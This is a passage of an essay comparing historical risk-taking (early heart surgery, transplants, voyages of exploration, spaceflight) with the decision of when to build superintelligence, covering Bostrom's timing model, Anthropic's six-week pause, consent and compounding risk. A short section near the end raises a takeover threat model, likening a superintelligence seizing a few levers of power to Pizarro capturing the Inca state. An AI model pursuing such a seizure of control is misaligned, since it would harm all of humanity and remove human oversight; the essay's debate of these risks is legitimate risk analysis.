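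Elliott Cutler operated on the mitral valve of a 12-year-old in Boston in 1923. The patient survived the operation and died of pneumonia four years later. Cutler operated on seven more patients, but according to *Minimally Invasive Mitral Valve Surgery* the method did not bring long-term success, and a moratorium began in 1929. In London, Henry Souttar operated on one patient in 1925 and never got another. Sellors (1969), in *Surgical Aspects of Rheumatic Heart Disease*, recalls surgeons complaining that "the dead hand of medical cardiology" held the subject back for another 25 years. He thought this was not entirely fair, because surgery was not ready. *The most influential papers in mitral valve surgery; a bibliometric analysis* records that Dwight Harken and Laurence Ellis had published a series of 1,571 such operations by 1964.

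Heart transplants went through a shorter pause. Christiaan Barnard performed the first from one human to another in Cape Town in December 1967, and surgeons around the world carried out about a hundred the following year. Most of the patients died within months, usually because their bodies rejected the new heart or the anti-rejection drugs left them open to infection. Most hospitals stopped doing transplants, but Norman Shumway's team at Stanford continued on a small scale. The team learned to detect rejection early by taking tiny samples of the heart, and in the early 1980s it adopted a better anti-rejection drug, cyclosporine. Heart transplants then became a standard treatment.

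Waiting helped in both cases because surgeons kept learning. Harken learned how much handling a heart could stand by removing shell fragments from soldiers' hearts during the Second World War. Shumway's team learned from its own patients. If every surgeon had stopped operating for 20 years, the operations would have been little safer afterward. Likewise, a pause on building larger AI systems helps only if safety research continues.

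Waiting also did less harm than it seems. Many people died of narrowed mitral valves during the 1930s, but Cutler's operation would probably not have saved most of them, just as Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built now would not save anyone. The moratorium is harder to defend in its later years, when surgeons might already have been able to do better but had few chances to find out. Patients who died then may have died because the pause went on too long, which is the danger Bostrom sees in a permanent ban.

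The way surgeons learned is harder to copy. They found out what was wrong with the early operations by losing patients, and later patients benefited. If the first superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the failure. AI developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, as Anthropic and OpenAI had the chance to do in the summer of 2026, but those systems resemble Brunton's animals more than Cutler's patients. They can show that a method fails, but success with them doesn't prove that it will work on a much more capable system.

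Heart surgery was also easier to stop than AI development. Few surgeons wanted to try it, and they depended on cardiologists to send them patients, so a small number of skeptical doctors could halt the work. AI companies need no referrals, and each worries about what the others will do.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the paragraph quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race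 where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

This is close to the pause Bostrom prefers, in which a company uses part of its lead for safety work, though it comes before a new system is trained and not after. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the usual picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. In Bostrom's model the risk can fall, but only as time passes. For Amodei, *r* depends on people's choices, and a careful company could achieve more in six weeks than a careless one in a year.

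Some readers of the announcement were suspicious. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining its latest models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Neither had direct evidence.

Even a sincere delay in one stage of AI development may do little to slow the whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It expects a longer delay from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before using each new model to help develop its successors.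 If Anthropic continued this practice throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

Whether two to three days is disappointing depends on the purpose of the delay. At the current death rate, about 7 million people die in six weeks, but only about 340,000 to 510,000 die in two to three days. If Anthropic gets six extra weeks of security and alignment work from a delay of a few days, Bostrom should consider the delay well worth it. The delay is much too short for Lifland, who wants time for everyone's safety research to catch up. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so will probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard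 to negotiate that agreement. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

A commenter on the announcement recalled that Amodei has put P(doom) at 15 to 25 percent. If safety research removed 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, bringing a 20 percent risk down to 1 percent would take 28 years. If it removed 50 percent a year, that would take a little over four. In Bostrom's model, the best delay at the faster rate is 2.6 years, with launch once the risk falls to 3 percent, so the model supports only part of the four-year wait. It does not support the 28-year wait, even with a realistic death rate, because too many people now alive would die before it ended. Anyone who would wait that long must value something besides those people's remaining years.

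## One patient or everyone: whose lives are at stake

When a heart operation fails, one patient dies, everyone else carries on, and the surgeons may change their methods. If a superintelligence killed everyone at once, nobody would be left to recover or learn. We can call this feature of a risk shared fate. Ordinary surgery doesn't have it, and this difference is the most serious objection to Bostrom's analogy.

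Bostrom thinks that everyone has the disease, so it is fairer to picture a world of heart patients than one sick man gambling with the lives of healthy strangers. A single operation will either cure all the patients or kill them all. Whether that is worse than eight billion separate operations depends on whether anything matters besides the patients.

### Who the patient is

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. Its main consequence, according to Elliott's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), is that, other things being equal, we may create people who would enjoy good lives but don't have to. Elliott argues that every version of the view is mistaken. The impersonal view also counts possible future people.

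"The patient is dying" is plainly true if the patient is the eight billion people now alive, but much less clear if it is humanity, because others are born as people die. Humanity could still be destroyed by a danger other than AI, and Bostrom thinks such dangers are likely to grow, so the baseline isn't perfectly safe whichever patient is meant.

The timing formula shows roughly how much this matters. Individuals in Bostrom's model die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year. The equivalent for humanity is the yearly chance of extinction from something other than AI, which nobody knows. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year, humanity is most likely to survive if the launch is delayed 29 years, when the risk is just under 1 percent. For individuals, the best delay was eight months, when the risk was 19 percent. Even if the yearly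 chance of extinction were 1 in 100, the best delay for humanity would be about eight years.

In his 2025 paper, Häggström thought people who warn about AI could leave future generations out of the argument, because AI might kill everyone now living by 2030. He had come to see arguments about future generations as "an impractical detour." He cited one based on Bostrom's estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could yet live on Earth. On that figure, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an average loss of 10 billion lives, more than everyone alive today. Bostrom's paper suggests that such arguments may be necessary, because someone who counts only the living might accept the risk that alarms Häggström. In his reply to that paper, Häggström objects that it leaves out future generations, whom he cares about.

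### What the patient wants

People who care only about the living can still object to the surgery analogy. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented under Bostrom's paper that a count of quality-adjusted life years leaves out things ordinary people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. In Kulveit's version of the analogy, a utilitarian planner decides when to operate without considering the patient's own preferences.

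Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He had already argued in the paper that concern for children roughly cancels out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more time to wait, but they might accept an earlier one for her sake. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it, and pointed out that most people already use devices they don't understand. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction, which he had "(lamely) set aside for possible future work."

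That last answer is the least satisfactory. The wish for humanity to continue belongs to people alive now, so it doesn't have to be left to a paper about people who aren't. Another commenter made this point by distinguishing two kinds of person-affecting view. On the first, all that matters is how well living people's lives go, so extinction is bad only because it cuts those lives short. The second also counts their goals, so every living person who wants humanity to survive gives us a further reason to avoid extinction. Bostrom's models are of the first kind, and Kulveit's objection is strongest against them.

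Bostrom's more general defense was that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. It might be one part of a more plausible ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament," an imagined assembly in which moral theories have seats according to how credible they are. He argued that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study one part at a time. That is a good reason to write the paper, but the policy the person-affecting view favors might be rejected once other moral theories are considered.

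Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper to support speeding up AI and fall back on its caveats when challenged. Bostrom found this plausible and said that staying on message had never been his strength.

### Would our ancestors have gambled?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, objected more harshly. He compared the paper to advice for someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Bostrom's models count the death of every living person in full, but they do leave out the future people who would never be born. Another commenter added that many people hold person-affecting views out of altruism, because they think helping people who are suffering is more urgent than creating happy new ones.

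Habryka's better argument is that the same analysis would have led any earlier generation "to gamble everything on extremely tenuous chances of immortality," and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result.

We can test this with the go/no-go model. Imagine that in 1700 an alchemist offers the world an elixir that will either let everyone live another 1,400 years or kill them all. If people can otherwise expect 30 more years, drinking it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of success is above 30/1,400, or about 2 percent, so under the model they should accept a 97 percent chance of extinction. They should refuse if the chance of success is one in a million, so the model doesn't support gambling on every hope of immortality. But 2 percent is tenuous enough for Habryka's purposes, and the necessary chance would be even smaller if the elixir promised a longer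 life.

Most of us are glad that nobody in 1700 took such a gamble, and we would probably think it wrong if someone had. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can answer that if people then had gambled and lost, we would never have existed, so nobody would have missed out. This answer is consistent, but a defender who gives it can no longer claim that the view agrees with ordinary moral judgment.

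Bostrom and Habryka also disagreed about what ordinary judgment is. Bostrom argued that voters and governments care little about people who might exist thousands of years from now, and not much about living foreigners. He said they spend far more on today's citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave their descendants in debt. Habryka replied that governments plan decades ahead on climate and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. He was also confident that almost any politician, if asked, would call it a catastrophe if everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died.

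Another commenter sided with Bostrom, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues. Participants in that study did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. The commenter accepted that most people care somewhat about humanity's future but doubted that this concern would outweigh their fear of Alzheimer's disease or of losing their parents.

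Both sides could be right. As Habryka said, caring less about future people than about living ones is very different from not caring whether future people exist. Bostrom's evidence shows that most people don't care equally about living and future people, but he sets their concern for future generations to zero in his models. The important question is how much his result would change if they cared a little.

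### Giving up a tenth

The reader who found the misprint in Bostrom's table of delays calculated how much longer people could wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the scenario with a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent safety progress a year, purely selfish people would wait eight months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to accept 1,008 years could wait about 11 years.

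The table adds the risk at launch and the share of people alive today who would die before then, at the death rate in Bostrom's model. The rows for 1 and 50 percent apply the reader's method to the same scenario.

| Life expectancy given up | Delay | Risk at launch | People who die before launch | Life expectancy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 19% | 2% | 1,120 years |
| 1% | 3.4 years | 14% | 8% | 1,110 years |
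| 10% | 11 years | 6% | 24% | 1,008 years |
| 50% | 38 years | 0.4% | 62% | 560 years |

A sacrifice of just 1 percent makes the delay five times as long. Around the best launch date, what people gain from another month of research almost equals what they lose by waiting, so they can wait well past that date without losing much. Bostrom's short delay is therefore much less secure than his claim that the baseline isn't safe. When the reader applied the 10 percent sacrifice to all the scenarios in Bostrom's main table, every delay grew by at least four years, and many grew by 10 to 20. (If safety research is making no progress, the sacrifice achieves nothing, as the reader acknowledged.)

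The effect is larger with a more realistic death rate. If 1 percent of people die each year, the best delay in this scenario for people who care only about their own remaining years is more than eight and a half years. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy could reasonably wait about 28 years, by which time the risk is down to 1 percent.

The average loss of 112 years per person would not be spread evenly, though. Most people would live to see a safer launch and come out ahead, but nearly a quarter, most of them old or ill, would die before it happened. If a young person volunteers to give up a tenth of everyone's life expectancy, most of the loss would fall on other people.

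### The people who would die waiting

Those people are the main concern of Bostrom's defenders. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that vast numbers of future lives can settle the question. It argues that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point would not, since nearly a billion people would die in the meantime.

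"Nearly a billion" is a little high, because about 620 million people die in ten years at today's rate. The reasoning still holds if only living people count. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million deaths, far fewer than the 620 million over ten years. Ten points are equivalent to about 800 million deaths, far more than the 62 million in a single year. On this rough count, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point for each year of waiting.

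The essay defends counting only the living by arguing that we can't predict the effects of our choices over billions of years, and that nobody would accept a devastating war today because of such a prediction. That is persuasive about most policies, but Habryka pointed out in his exchange with Bostrom that extinction is an exception, because we know that a country has no future if everyone in it is dead.

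The essay also argues that an asteroid might leave the Earth lifeless, whereas an AI that killed everyone would still be there and might build a civilization of its own. The loss would then be eight billion human lives, but not everything that could have followed. For someone who takes the impersonal view and thinks an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one, this removes much of the difference between one patient and everyone. But that is a lot to assume about a system that had just killed everyone, and the essay's own doubts about long-range prediction apply here too.

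The essay's case for speed doesn't really depend on accepting a large danger. It puts the risk of extinction from AI very low and expresses doubt that waiting would reduce it. A commenter who defended Bostrom on similar grounds admitted that the case for acceleration depended largely on the risk being low. A heart patient can have good reason to choose surgery even when the risk is high, so these defenders rely on something other than the surgery analogy.

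The same commenter argued that a pause would do living people "grave harm." Someone objected that a delayed cure is only a missed benefit, so a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure for cancer does not harm people the way a factory that gives them cancer does. The commenter replied that a legal ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. That comparison is better than retirement because a ban stops people who want to go ahead. But the gunman is wrong because the operation endangers only the patient. If it might also kill everyone else in the hospital, the police would be right to stop it.

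### Decker's argument

Decker's argument that everyone will die anyway doesn't depend on the risk being low. He calls extinction "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen." He thinks death harms nobody once it has happened, because a dead person no longer exists to mind it. He therefore gives a world without people a value of zero, not a negative one.

To explain why only the living should count, he imagines offering people immortality in exchange for some risk of death. He believes everyone now alive would accept. The people who would be born in a world without advanced AI would refuse, because they would risk never existing. But he thinks their refusal makes little sense as an objection, since who is born depends on tiny accidents. If a conception happens slightly later, a different person is born, so almost any change to the world would replace those future people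 with others. To count their refusal, we would have to ask everybody who could ever have existed, and he thinks we can't know what would be right for them.

Decker is right that we can't pick out any future person whom extinction would wrong. But people can want future generations to exist without caring which individuals belong to them, much as a couple can want a child before they know who the child will be.

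His remark about shuffling deaths is a bigger problem for his own side. If it doesn't much matter when people die, there is little point in building a superintelligence so that they die in 1,400 years instead of 40. Bostrom's case depends on later deaths being much better than earlier ones. A commenter on Decker's post made a similar point, that if only the welfare of the living counts, bringing their deaths forward is "a really big deal."

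Decker's belief that everyone alive would take the deal is also doubtful. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, although they were offered much less than immortality.

### A gamble and a lottery

The reader who calculated the 10 percent sacrifice was also the critic who drew from Bostrom's footnote the deal in which 97 percent of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. He later extended the argument to Bostrom's timing models. Call the risk at the best launch date R percent. The reader compared two deals:

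- **The gamble:** there is an R percent chance that everyone dies. Otherwise, everyone gets a much longer life.
- **The lottery:** R percent of people, chosen at random, die for certain. Everyone else gets a much longer life.

For example, if the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of it each year, life expectancy in Bostrom's basic timing model peaks at 774 years when the launch happens at a risk of 32 percent. At that risk, the lottery would kill about 2.6 billion people.

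In the model, the two deals are equally good because each person has the same chance of dying and the same reward for surviving. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the lottery, because the survivors could have children and preserve much of what people value. The reader thought nearly everyone would find the lottery horrible, and if it is, the gamble is even worse. He compared looking for the best launch date to modeling the best time to commit an atrocity.

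Bostrom distinguished a deliberate killing from letting technology advance. He also replied that a lottery gives people equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would mind. The reader had anticipated a related worry, that the lottery would split up families, and suggested drawing lots for whole groups of relatives and friends.

Suppose all eight billion people have separate operations, each with a 32 percent risk of death. About 2.6 billion will die, as in the lottery, and there is practically no chance that everyone will. This would be a terrible toll, but if each patient had chosen the operation because the alternative was worse, few people would call it an atrocity. Much of the lottery's horror therefore comes from killing people who never agreed to take part. The reader is right that the gamble is worse than the lottery, but can't assume that it is horrible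 for that reason alone.

He is still right that the gamble is worse than the separate operations for anyone who wants humanity to continue. Someone who would accept a 32 percent risk of dying in surgery should insist on a lower risk before launching a superintelligence, because a failed launch would also end everything they hoped to leave behind. How much lower depends on how much they value those things.

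### Consent

Each patient can also refuse a separate operation, but people can't individually refuse the launch of a superintelligence. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent." He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for everyone to have a veto.

Bostrom partly addressed this in his reply to Kulveit. In the surgery case, he said, the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone else can still analyze the tradeoffs to help the patient choose. Likewise, his paper could inform a decision about AI without settling who should make it. This distinction is fair, since a doctor who explains the odds isn't forcing anyone to have an operation. But Bostrom also expects that the process that actually decides will probably not be the most legitimate one, which in the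 analogy means that the surgeon may start operating before the patient has decided.

Doctors sometimes operate without the patient's consent. If someone arrives unconscious and will die without immediate treatment, doctors generally assume the patient would have agreed and go ahead. If there is time, they ask a relative or another representative, who tries to decide as the patient would have. If nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, doctors do what seems best for the patient. A patient who is awake and able to decide can refuse treatment, even if the doctors think refusing is foolish.

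People alive today can say what they want, so neither exception fits them. A government or company that guessed their wishes might guess wrong, as the hospital patients' representatives did in the study by Tsevat and colleagues. Future generations are more like the unconscious patient, since nobody can ask them. On the impersonal view, someone ought to speak for them and would probably ask for a long delay, but on a strict person-affecting view they don't need a representative.

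Even the majority Häggström asks for would fall short of the medical standard, since one patient's agreement never permits an operation on another who has refused. No hospital would operate on every patient in a ward just because most of them voted for it. We therefore can't use the surgery analogy to work out how large a majority would be enough.

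## Voyages of exploration: the losses and who bore them

A heart surgeon can usually tell a patient how many people have survived the operation. Explorers often had no such figure because nobody had made the trip before. Part of the voyage analogy's appeal is that the people building superintelligence are more like explorers than heart patients in this respect.

### The case for setting sail

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels to the risks of superintelligence, describes how Portugal, a small and relatively poor kingdom, used modestly better ships, cannon and navigation to set up fortified trading posts overseas. The Portuguese later took a large share of the Asian spice trade. China's Ming rulers, by contrast, stopped sending their great fleets to the Indian Ocean in the 1430s, and Europeans later dominated those waters.

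According to this argument, societies that sent out ships gained knowledge and wealth that cautious ones did not. No captain could have proved beforehand that his voyage was safe, so a rule requiring proof would have kept every ship in port and kept sailors from learning how to make voyages safer. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that safety comes from learning from errors over time, so people who attempt less leave more of their errors uncorrected. For example, hundreds of Commodore George Anson's men died of scurvy in the 1740s, and the naval surgeon James Lind dedicated his 1753 book on the disease to Anson. The Royal Navy eventually made lemon juice a standard ration.

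Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, compares people reading about AI today to Europeans hearing about the Americas around 1500. Travelers' reports could have meant a few profitable islands, whole continents or the Fountain of Youth. The reports came from adventurers who exaggerated to pay for their next trip. The middle possibility, continents, proved correct, but Douthat says nobody could have been certain of that in 1500, and that the equivalent view of AI may be wrong.

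### Counting the crews

A fair test has to include voyages that failed and people who did not come back. These are historians' figures for five famous expeditions.

| Voyage | Crew sent | Crew returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, 1492–93 | about 90 | about 50 | Reached the Caribbean and took it for Asia |
| Vasco da Gama, 1497–99 | 150 to 170 | 55 by some accounts, about half by others | Opened the sea route to India |
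| Magellan, 1519–22 | about 270 | about 90 | First voyage around the world |
| Anson, 1740–44 | 1,854 | 188 with Anson, plus some from ships that had turned back or sunk | Captured a Spanish treasure ship |
| Franklin, 1845 | 129 | 0 | Failed to get through the Northwest Passage |

About 90 of Magellan's men survived. The figure people often give, 18, counts only those who arrived in Spain on the *Victoria*, the one ship to go all the way around. The Portuguese had captured another 12 in the Cape Verde islands, and four or five from a second ship got home after years of hard labor. The other 55, more than half of the survivors, had refused to go on and turned back in 1520, before the fleet reached the Pacific. Magellan himself died in the Philippines.

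Anson's voyage fits the analogy least well, since he was commanding warships against Spain and not exploring.

A defender of the analogy can accept these losses and still think the voyages were worthwhile. The *Victoria*'s cargo of cloves roughly paid for Magellan's whole expedition, and the route to India was worth far more than the ships da Gama lost. But this list is not a representative sample.

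### Voyages that left no story

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging only from the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. In 1291 the brothers Ugolino and Vadino Vivaldi left Genoa with two galleys, hoping to reach India by the Atlantic, and nobody heard from them again. Da Gama succeeded two centuries later. The Portuguese explorer Gaspar Corte-Real disappeared in the North Atlantic in 1501, and his brother Miguel disappeared the next year while looking for him.

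People who judge whether bold voyages were worthwhile by thinking first of Columbus, da Gama and Magellan have chosen the cases by their results. Comparisons between societies can have the same problem. Portugal comes to mind because da Gama came back, while Genoa gained nothing from the Vivaldis' attempt. Even Anson's terrible voyage reached the public as a success, because he brought home treasure and a survivor's account became a bestseller.

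The voyages people remember tend to be great successes or dramatic catastrophes, such as Franklin's expedition, which is famous because it failed. Few are ordinary failures. The famous successes show that a dangerous voyage can be worthwhile, but nobody has a complete list of voyages, so nobody knows what share were worth their losses.

### Columbus and his critics

Columbus's critics knew the Earth was round, contrary to the popular story, and objected that he had greatly underestimated its size. He put Japan about 2,400 nautical miles west of the Canary Islands, when the real distance is about 10,600. At the speed he made in 1492, sailing the real distance would have taken around four months. Magellan's men spent a little over three months crossing the Pacific and ended up eating leather and sawdust.

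Columbus survived because he ran into land that neither he nor his critics knew about, so his success doesn't show that he had better judgment than they did.

Ferdinand and Isabella may still have been right to back Columbus. They were risking three small ships and a modest sum of money, and the possible gain was enormous. A sponsor who can afford the loss can sensibly fund a plan that will probably fail. The sailors, who were risking their lives, might have disagreed. If Columbus had proposed to take the entire population of Castile, his error about the distance should have been reason enough to refuse.

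### A hundred ships or one

Suppose a hundred ships set out on separate routes with 50 people on each, and every ship has an independent 20 percent chance of sinking with everyone aboard. About 20 ships will sink. Now suppose all 5,000 people board one ship with the same 20 percent risk.

| | A hundred ships | One ship |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | about 1 in 5 billion | 4 in 5 |
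| Chance that everybody dies | less than 1 in 10<sup>69</sup> | 1 in 5 |

Each passenger has the same chance of dying on the single ship as in the fleet. The single ship will probably arrive without losing anyone, but the fleet is almost certain to have survivors, who can carry on and learn from what went wrong. If 20 ships sail each year at a constant 20 percent risk of sinking, about 20 will sink in five years. If the sailors learn enough each year to cut the risk by a quarter, about 12 will sink.

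The survivors can also help one another. By the time da Gama was on his way home, too many men had died for him to sail three ships, so he scuttled the *São Rafael* and divided her crew between the other two. Help can also come from outside the fleet. After HMS *Wager*, one of Anson's ships, ran aground off Chile, the captain's small party escaped with the help of the local Chono people. If everyone were aboard one ship, there would be no other crew to join and nobody outside to help.

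Real fleets fall between the two cases, because ships that sail together face the same dangers. In 1500 one storm sank four of the 13 ships that Pedro Álvares Cabral was taking to India. Ice trapped both of Franklin's ships in the same strait. If two ships each had an independent 20 percent risk of being lost, the chance of losing both would be 4 percent, but if the same ice threatens both, the chance is closer to 20 percent.

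A fleet protects a venture only if one ship can sink without taking the others down. Several companies are building separate AI systems, but this offers no such protection if any one company's superintelligence could kill everyone. In that case, each additional company raises the overall risk. If ten companies each carried an independent 2 percent risk of causing extinction, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 percent.

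It was unreasonable to demand that explorers prove their voyages safe, but the same demand may be reasonable in other cases. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) gives the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A sponsor with a hundred ships can ignore a risk to one of them, but nobody should ignore the same risk to a ship carrying everyone. People can use the rule to decide which dangers to take seriously, but it doesn't settle how much risk to accept.

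Someone might reply that everyone should board the ship anyway, because people who stay in port will die too. This is a serious argument, but it is Bostrom's surgery analogy applied to a voyage. The history of exploration adds nothing to it, since most people who stayed in Lisbon were in no more danger than usual.

### Staking everything more than once

If a gamble has a probability *p* of destroying everything, the chance of surviving it is 1 − *p*. The chance of surviving *n* such gambles, if they are independent, is:

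(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a 20 percent risk, the chance of surviving two rounds is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. It keeps shrinking from there.

| Risk in each round | Survive 5 rounds | Survive 10 rounds | Survive 20 rounds | Survive 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 13% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 1 in 5 billion |

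Someone who repeatedly stakes everything will probably be ruined, even when every bet is good by expected value. Imagine a merchant whose voyages each have an 80 percent chance of tripling his money and a 20 percent chance of losing it all, so that a voyage multiplies his money by 2.4 on average. If he puts everything he has into one ship ten times in a row, his average result is more than 6,000 times his original fortune. But that average comes entirely from the 11 percent of cases in which every voyage succeeds and he becomes extremely rich, while in the other 89 percent he loses everything.

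If he spreads his money equally over ten independent ships each time, his average result is the same, but his chance of ruin over the ten rounds drops to about one in a million.

Real merchants spread their risk by owning ships in fractions, such as sixteenths or sixty-fourths, so that one person could hold small parts of many ships instead of the whole of one. The English East India Company raised the money for its first voyage, in 1601, from more than 200 people. If the ships had sunk, these investors would have shared the loss, which would have been much easier to bear than if one of them had paid for everything.

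Sailors couldn't spread their risk in this way, because each had only one life. Juan Sebastián Elcano, who brought the *Victoria* home in 1522, joined another expedition three years later and died in the Pacific. Hernando de Bustamante, a barber-surgeon who had also survived Magellan's voyage, went on the same expedition and died near the Maldives in 1533. The *Victoria* stayed in service until it disappeared in the Atlantic in 1570.

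For AI, the formula matters if developers keep releasing systems that could each kill everyone, the pattern Häggström warned about. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same, but it could fall. If the first system carries a 20 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, humanity's chance of surviving never falls below about 65 percent, however many systems follow. Humanity may therefore survive a long series of releases, but only if the risk shrinks fast enough. Even then, most of the risk comes from the first few systems, before anyone has learned much.

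### Astronauts

Crewed spaceflight is the closest modern equivalent to these voyages. The crews are volunteers who know they could die, and NASA sometimes publishes the odds.

In March 2026 NASA's inspector general reported on the planned Artemis moon landings. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives the threshold for the risk of losing the crew as 1 in 30 for each of the first two landing missions as a whole. The comparable figures were 1 in 10 for Apollo and 1 in 70 for the space shuttle. NASA has no way to rescue astronauts who run into trouble on the moon.

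The Apollo figure is the same 10 percent as in the plane analogy, so sensible people do sometimes board a craft with a one-in-ten chance of killing them if the purpose matters enough to them. However, each Apollo crew was risking only its own three lives.

Even skilled engineers can get the odds badly wrong. Wall (2026) reports in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* that shuttle managers thought the risk of losing a crew was 1 in 100, but NASA later worked out that it had been 1 in 10 on the early flights. The managers could easily have missed this, because even at 1 in 10 there is a 35 percent chance that ten flights in a row will return safely.

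Later estimates were optimistic too. NASA OIG's *Space Shuttle Safety Upgrades*, a 2002 announcement of an audit, put the risk of a catastrophic failure during launch at 1 in 556, down from 1 in 78 in 1986. The following year, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up because of damage suffered at launch. One accident can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but over the whole program the shuttles lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

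By 2026 NASA had become more reluctant to put numbers on risk. Before Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the moon, officials told reporters they had too little data to do so. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that about half of new rockets have historically succeeded on their first flight, though this one had already flown once without a crew. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* adds that Orion, the crew capsule, had lacked a complete life support system on that flight, and that the astronauts would at times be days from Earth.

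The Artemis II crew landed safely on April 10, according to NASA's *Artemis II Splashdown and Recovery*. Their safe return is weak evidence of how much risk they took, since it was 90 percent likely if the risk was 1 in 10 and 99 percent likely if the risk was 1 in 100.

NASA's managers underestimated the shuttle's risk by a factor of ten, even with test flights and decades of experience. AI developers have less evidence to draw on and could err in either direction, but people who want to launch are more likely to underestimate the risk.

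### Who paid

Sponsors such as Ferdinand and Isabella stayed ashore and risked their money, while the crews risked their lives. Not all of the crew members had volunteered. Da Gama carried convicts he could send ashore first in places that might be dangerous. The Admiralty filled out Anson's crews with about 260 army pensioners, many of them old or ill. In 1511 António de Abreu set out for the Spice Islands with 120 Portuguese sailors, 60 enslaved people and two local pilots. The usual figures include 80 Portuguese survivors but no count of how many enslaved people survived.

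The people the explorers reached suffered most. Estimates vary widely, but many historians think the native population of the Americas fell by around 90 percent in the century or so after 1492, largely because of diseases the Europeans brought. Nobody had asked these people whether the voyages should go ahead. Anyone who says that exploration was worth the risk is counting the gains of the societies that sent the ships and leaving out these losses.

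*Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares humanity to the people already living in the lands that explorers reached. Francisco Pizarro, with a few hundred Spaniards, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and dismantled a state of millions that civil war and disease had already weakened. The essay argues that a superintelligence might likewise need to seize only a few critical levers of power. This doesn't show that a superintelligence would behave like Pizarro. But people who use the voyage analogy tend to picture themselves as the explorers, and the analogy gives no reason to think humanity wouldn't be in the position of the Inca.

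Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has asked the people AI puts at risk for their consent either. Unlike royal sponsors, AI developers would themselves die if a superintelligence killed everyone. They therefore have a reason to be careful that Isabella didn't have, but that doesn't give anyone else a say in whether to take the risk.

### Risks the size of a ship

The best defense of the voyage analogy is that most uses of AI, like the voyages, don't put everyone at risk at once. If a hundred hospitals each try a program that reads X-rays, with doctors checking its results, and it works badly in 20 of them, those 20 can stop using it and the other 80 can find out what went wrong. Some patients may suffer, which is a reason to start small and ask their permission. But if every hospital had to wait for proof that the program could never fail, patients would lose the benefit and nobody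 would learn how to improve it. The same is true of a driverless taxi service in one city or a bank's system for spotting fraud. The voyage analogy is a good argument against treating such projects as though they could end the world.

It works less well if all hundred hospitals buy the same program. A hidden flaw could then affect them all on the same day, as the ice trapped both of Franklin's ships. The hospitals could recover even from this as long as they still employed people who could read X-rays.

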